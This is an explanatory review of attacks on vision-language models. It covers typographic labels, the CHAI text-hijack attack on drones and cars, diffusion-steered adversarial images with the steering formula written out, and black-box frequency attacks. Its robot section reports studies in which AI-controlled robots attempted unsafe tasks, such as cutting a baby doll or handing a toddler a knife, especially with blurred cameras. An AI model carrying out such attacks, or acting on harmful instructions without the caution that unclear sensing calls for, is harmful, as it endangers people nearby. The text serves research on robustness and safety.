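Few tests of counterattacks go beyond classification with CLIP. Chen and colleagues do test full vision-language models, comparing their own SmoothShift with TTC and about a dozen other defences on captioning and question answering. But in their main evaluation, too, the attacker designs the attack against the undefended model. DOC has no published scores on either task. The DOC paper calls the transfer to larger vision-language models straightforward, but a counterattack there would have to repair hundreds of patch vectors, whereas CLIP's classifications depend on a single vector.

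## Misleading images that are not limited to small pixel changes

Robust encoders and counterattacks both defend against changes of a few steps per colour value, but many misleading images are different. A sticker with the wrong word on it, an odd camera angle or a smeared lens can mislead a model without anyone searching for a harmful pattern of pixels. Training against small pixel changes seems to help little with such images. In a 2026 comparison of 22 models, the adversarially trained versions of CLIP mostly did worse than ordinary ones.

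### What a pixel budget leaves out

A paper label stuck on an object might cover 5% of a 336 × 336 photograph and change every value there by 100 steps. That is 25 times the largest change allowed at 4/255, though 95% of the picture stays the same. The Euclidean length of this perturbation is about 51, compared with 9.1 for changing every value in the image by 4/255. Adversarial training uses only perturbations within the 4/255 limit, so the model never trains on anything like the label.

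Some misleading images have no perturbation to measure. An unaltered photograph of a lizard half hidden in leaves may fool a model, and an image generator can produce a confusing scene from scratch. Neither image has a clean original, so researchers can't calculate how far a model's score drops between clean and perturbed versions. They can only compare models on the same images, or one model on different sets of images.

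Some changes to an image's frequency content stay within the pixel budget, and others exceed it. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies carry lighting and overall shapes, and the high ones carry edges and texture. Brightening every pixel in a photograph by ten steps exceeds a budget of 4/255, though the photograph hardly looks different. A faint ripple that changes each pixel by at most four steps stays within that budget.

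### Words in the picture

If a cat sits next to a sign that reads "dog", CLIP's image vector reflects both the animal and the word, and the word may decide the classification. This is called a typographic attack. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) attributes CLIP's reliance on text to its training on web images. In the paper's heatmaps, the regions that most affect CLIP's output shift from the object to the text.

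A typographic attack requires a printer but no gradients or access to the model. Attackers can also choose the words to change what a machine does, as in CHAI, an attack on drones and self-driving cars. According to UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026), its highest success rates were 95.5% when a drone had to track an object, 81.8% with driverless cars and 68.1% when a drone had to choose a landing place. Typical rates may be lower. The tests targeted GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. The drone tests ran in simulators, while the driving tests used real photographs and a small robotic car in a university corridor.

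### Steering an image generator

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At step $t$ it has a noisy image $x_t$, and its network estimates the score, which is the direction in which $x_t$ would become a more probable image:

$$s(x_t) \approx \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$$

An attacker can add a second direction. The attacker picks a target vector $v$, such as a vision encoder's output for a photograph of a cat. At each step, the attacker estimates the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ from the noisy one and calculates which change would bring its features closer to the target. In a simple form, the steered score is

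$$\tilde{s}(x_t) = s(x_t) + \lambda\, \nabla_{x_t} \cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_0(x_t)),\ v\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. The original score keeps the picture looking natural, and the added term makes the encoder misread it. If $\lambda$ is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the picture looks wrong. To keep the result close to a particular photograph, the attacker adds some noise to that photograph and starts from there.

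AdvDiffVLM, introduced in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024), applies this idea to targeted attacks. One module uses the score to embed the target's meaning in the image, and a second balances image quality against attack strength. The method repeats the process several times to embed more of the target. It generated images five to ten times faster than the attacks it was compared with, and its images transferred better to other models. The commercial models it attacked, such as GPT-4V, are now several generations old.

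Better transfer is plausible for the same reason FARE is a good surrogate. A diffusion model tends to remove patterns that don't occur in natural images, including the noise-like ones that fool only one encoder. The remaining patterns are more likely to be shapes or textures that many encoders recognise.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of attacks, distinguishes six roles for diffusion models. One is to steer the score. Another is to convert a photograph into the generator's internal representation, alter that slightly and generate the image again. The survey covers ten papers on vision-language models and eighteen on image classifiers, and it concludes that diffusion-based attacks still fall short against the leading closed models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses diffusion for protection, to stop vision-language models from working out where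 a photograph was taken.

Without a pixel budget, it is harder to say what counts as an error. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a change of 4/255, so "cat" is wrong. But a steered diffusion model might give the dog a cat's ears and muzzle, which could make "cat" a fair description. A success rate for such an attack therefore means little unless people have confirmed that the image still shows the original object.

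### The April 2026 audit

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues tested three kinds of misleading image. They tested printed words with RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs of objects in 100 categories with misleading labels physically attached, and with ordinary test images that had wrong class names added by computer. They tested difficult photographs with ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 unaltered images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A includes a photograph only if ResNet-50 classifiers got it wrong and gave the correct class a probability below 15%. People recognise about 90% of the objects.

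The third kind came from an image generator, Z-Image, which Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues left unmodified. They searched for misleading prompts instead:

1. Write 20 prompts for each of ten animals, with added details such as "stretching" or "foggy".
2. Generate images from each prompt and let a classifier name the animal.
3. Score each prompt by the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, and by how closely the images match the correct animal according to CLIP.
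4. Combine and mutate the best prompts, and repeat for eight generations.

The resulting prompts fooled the classifier more than 84% of the time. One describes two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. CLIP, not a person, checked that the images still showed the right animal, so people may also struggle to classify some of them.

The 22 models included four CLIP models with ordinary training, six robust ones (four FARE and two TeCoA) and four versions of SigLIP2, a newer encoder also trained on images and text. The other eight were four versions each of BLIP2 and PaliGemma 2, which have language models attached. The audit covered classification, question answering and segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an object.

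| Task | Ordinary test images | Most robust models | Clear weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ImageNet | SigLIP2 | CLIP on generated animals; robust CLIP on ImageNet-A and RTA-100 |
| Segmentation | PhraseCut | SigLIP2 | Most models on generated animals and added text; BLIP2 on generated animals and ImageNet-A, but less on added text |
| Question answering | VQAv2 | PaliGemma 2 | BLIP2 with the OPT language model on generated animals |

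In classification, CLIP named 38.25% of the generated animals correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100. Two of the three image sets contain only pictures that had already fooled some classifier, so low scores on them are partly a result of the selection, and the differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

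The causes of the errors seem to differ by image type. On images with printed words, a few of CLIP's attention heads (the units that combine information from different image patches) responded strongly to the text. Switching off certain heads individually changed accuracy by more than 15%, which suggests that a targeted repair might work. On ImageNet-A and the generated animals, no head stood out.

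The question-answering results are the hardest to interpret. CLIP-ViL is an older question-answering system that uses CLIP's features, while PaliGemma 2 is a complete vision-language model with its own encoder and language model. The audit counts PaliGemma 2's scores as SigLIP2 results, but much of the performance may come from the language model. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and answers for ImageNet-A and the generated animals. These pictures were selected because models misread them, and if GPT-4o misread some too, the answer key is wrong for those pictures.

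### Why robust CLIP might do worse

Surprisingly, robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the audit's tests. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning against artificial perturbations does not generalise to natural ones. That would explain why the training didn't help, but not why robust CLIP did worse.

One possible cause is that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the encoder worse at handling images unlike ImageNet's. The audit describes robust CLIP's ImageNet accuracy as comparable but also reports lower accuracy on standard benchmarks. These can both be true, since Nguyen and colleagues found that FARE and TeCoA stayed accurate on ImageNet but lost accuracy on other datasets. ImageNet-A has familiar class names but unfamiliar photographs, many of them cluttered. If this is the cause, robust CLIP should lose about as much accuracy on unfamiliar photographs that are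 not misleading.

Loss of detail could also contribute. Nie and colleagues found that FARE's first layer weakens fine detail, which an encoder may need to find a small or partly hidden object. Malik and colleagues found that FARE also did far worse than ordinary CLIP at low contrast and in heavy fog, and some of the audit's animal prompts specified fog.

Neither cause obviously explains the printed words. FARE and TeCoA both make LLaVA worse at reading, so a misleading label might be expected to affect them less. But a low score on RTA-100 doesn't show that the label did the damage. If an encoder recognises a share $a$ of the objects without labels, and the label misleads it on a share $m$ of those, its accuracy is

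$$\text{accuracy} = a\,(1-m)$$

Suppose ordinary CLIP recognises 90% of objects without labels, and adding a misleading written label makes it wrong on half of those, so it scores 45%. A robust encoder that recognises 60% and is misled on 40% of those scores 36%, even though the labels mislead it less often. Testing the same objects with and without labels would separate poor recognition from susceptibility to the labels. Counting how often the wrong answer is the word on the label would also help.

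Another reason FARE may not help with misleading printed words is that it is trained to reproduce the original CLIP's output on clean images. If the original CLIP responds to a printed label instead of the object, an encoder that copies it perfectly will too. TeCoA's loss uses the correct class name, so it could in principle teach the encoder to ignore a false label, but only if the training photographs contained such labels.

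Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself. It includes six robust encoders but fewer ordinary ones, and differences in encoder size could affect the result. A cleaner test would compare each robust encoder with the exact CLIP model it came from. Narrowing still seems the best-supported explanation for the results on difficult photographs, because other studies found it with matched encoders, but the cause of the results on printed words is unresolved.

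### Changing the frequencies

*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tests five models from the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and BLIP families on ten datasets of real and generated images. The attacker sees only the model's replies. At each step, the attack makes several slightly different versions of the image by altering some of its frequencies, submits them all, and keeps the one that moves the reply furthest in the desired direction.

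In one task, the model rated how real an image looked on a scale up to 10. Ratings below 4 counted as "generated", ratings above 6 as "real", and anything in between as undecided. The attack altered high frequencies, because generated images often differ from photographs in fine texture. It could make models rate generated images as real and real ones as generated. The models were unreliable even before the attack, often rating images from recent generators as real.

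In the other task, the model wrote captions and the attack altered middle frequencies, which carry more information about objects. It searched for the change that made the new caption $\tilde{Y}$ least similar to the original caption $Y$:

$$\min\ \cos\big(\psi(Y),\ \psi(\tilde{Y})\big)$$

where $\psi$ is CLIP's text encoder. The captions often became shorter and less informative, although the altered images looked the same to people.

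Vice and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements depend more on low-level image structure than on meaning. The authenticity test supports this only in part, because judging whether an image is generated may legitimately depend on texture. The caption test is more relevant to task criteria, but a fall in caption similarity doesn't show how many captions became wrong. For example, "a dog on a beach" is less informative than "a brown dog running on a beach at sunset", yet both may be correct.

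Repeated querying also inflates the apparent effect. If a model's rating is so unstable that any tiny change has a 10% chance of pushing it past the threshold, an attacker who tries 50 independent changes will succeed 99.5% of the time, whichever frequencies the changes affect. However, Vice and colleagues swapped the frequency ranges between the two tasks and report that this confirmed their choice of ranges, so instability alone probably doesn't explain the results.

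The first layer of FARE, a robust encoder, might suppress the high-frequency attack, but middle frequencies would get through more easily. Malik and colleagues' tests on damaged images suggest that any protection is uneven. JPEG compression and motion blur both remove fine detail, but FARE tolerated JPEG compression slightly better than ordinary CLIP did and motion blur much worse.

### Robots with blurred cameras

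Blur is a practical problem for robots, whose lenses get dirty and whose cameras move. In November 2026, Robocurve, which Y Combinator lists as a builder of independent robot benchmarks, tested how blur affects safety. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes the tests, called RoboSpoof. Five current models took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each received five unsafe instructions, such as using a knife on an object that turned out to be a baby doll, and the right response was always to refuse.

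The 900 trials were split equally among clear, blurred and altered camera images. The models attempted the unsafe task in about a quarter of the trials with clear images and nearly nine in ten with blurred ones. Robocurve altered the other images to hide the danger, for instance by showing an apple in place of the doll, and the models almost always went ahead. The most cautious model, Gemini 4 Argon, attempted fewer than half of the tasks with blurred images, while the other four attempted nearly all of them. But the altered images misled Gemini 4 Argon in most trials too.

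The altered images mainly confirm that a model's safety depends on what its cameras show, since a model that sees an apple has little reason to refuse to cut it. The blurred images show a failure of caution, because the models carried on even when they could no longer tell what the object was. Robocurve recommends safeguards that make a robot stop when it lacks information, even if the user insists. A robot that stops at every blur would be safe but useless, so a test with harmless tasks would show whether the models can stop selectively.

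All the props were harmless and a separate AI model graded the attempts, so the results measure how often the models attempted to act rather than how often someone would have been hurt.

Models can also act unsafely without misleading images. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) used five similar tasks, in simulation and on a real robot with normal cameras, and found that models' refusals in text do not reliably carry over to robot control. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models that were nearly always safe in written scenarios but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, although nobody had tampered with the images. The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so these rates don't predict how often such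 errors would happen in a home.

### Whether pixel training carries over

Adversarial fine-tuning of encoders, as in FARE and TeCoA, probably does not help against misleading images that go beyond small pixel changes. The audit found no sign of a general benefit on printed words or difficult photographs, and the losses in fog and blur also suggest that it does not help. The size of the harm is less certain because the audit did not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning.

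Adversarial training on web-scale data may avoid the harm without bringing a benefit. On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP did about as well as OpenCLIP, an ordinary encoder also trained on public web data, even though ΔCLIP is far more robust to pixel attacks. This comparison suggests that the narrow training data harmed the fine-tuned encoders more than the adversarial images did.

There is no direct comparison between robust and ordinary encoders on images made by a steered diffusion model. The transfer results give some reason to doubt that robust encoders would help. Perturbations computed on FARE fool other encoders because they alter meaningful features, and a steered diffusion model also alters such features. A robust encoder has learned to ignore fragile patterns, but this kind of attack doesn't depend on those patterns.

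Robocurve's tests don't compare a model before and after adversarial training either. Even an encoder more resistant to blur could not recover an object the camera no longer shows clearly, so the model would still have to detect when to stop.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues recommend training on more varied and more difficult images. SigLIP2's lead in their audit fits that advice. But SigLIP2 also differs from CLIP in its training loss and design, so we can't attribute the lead to the data alone.
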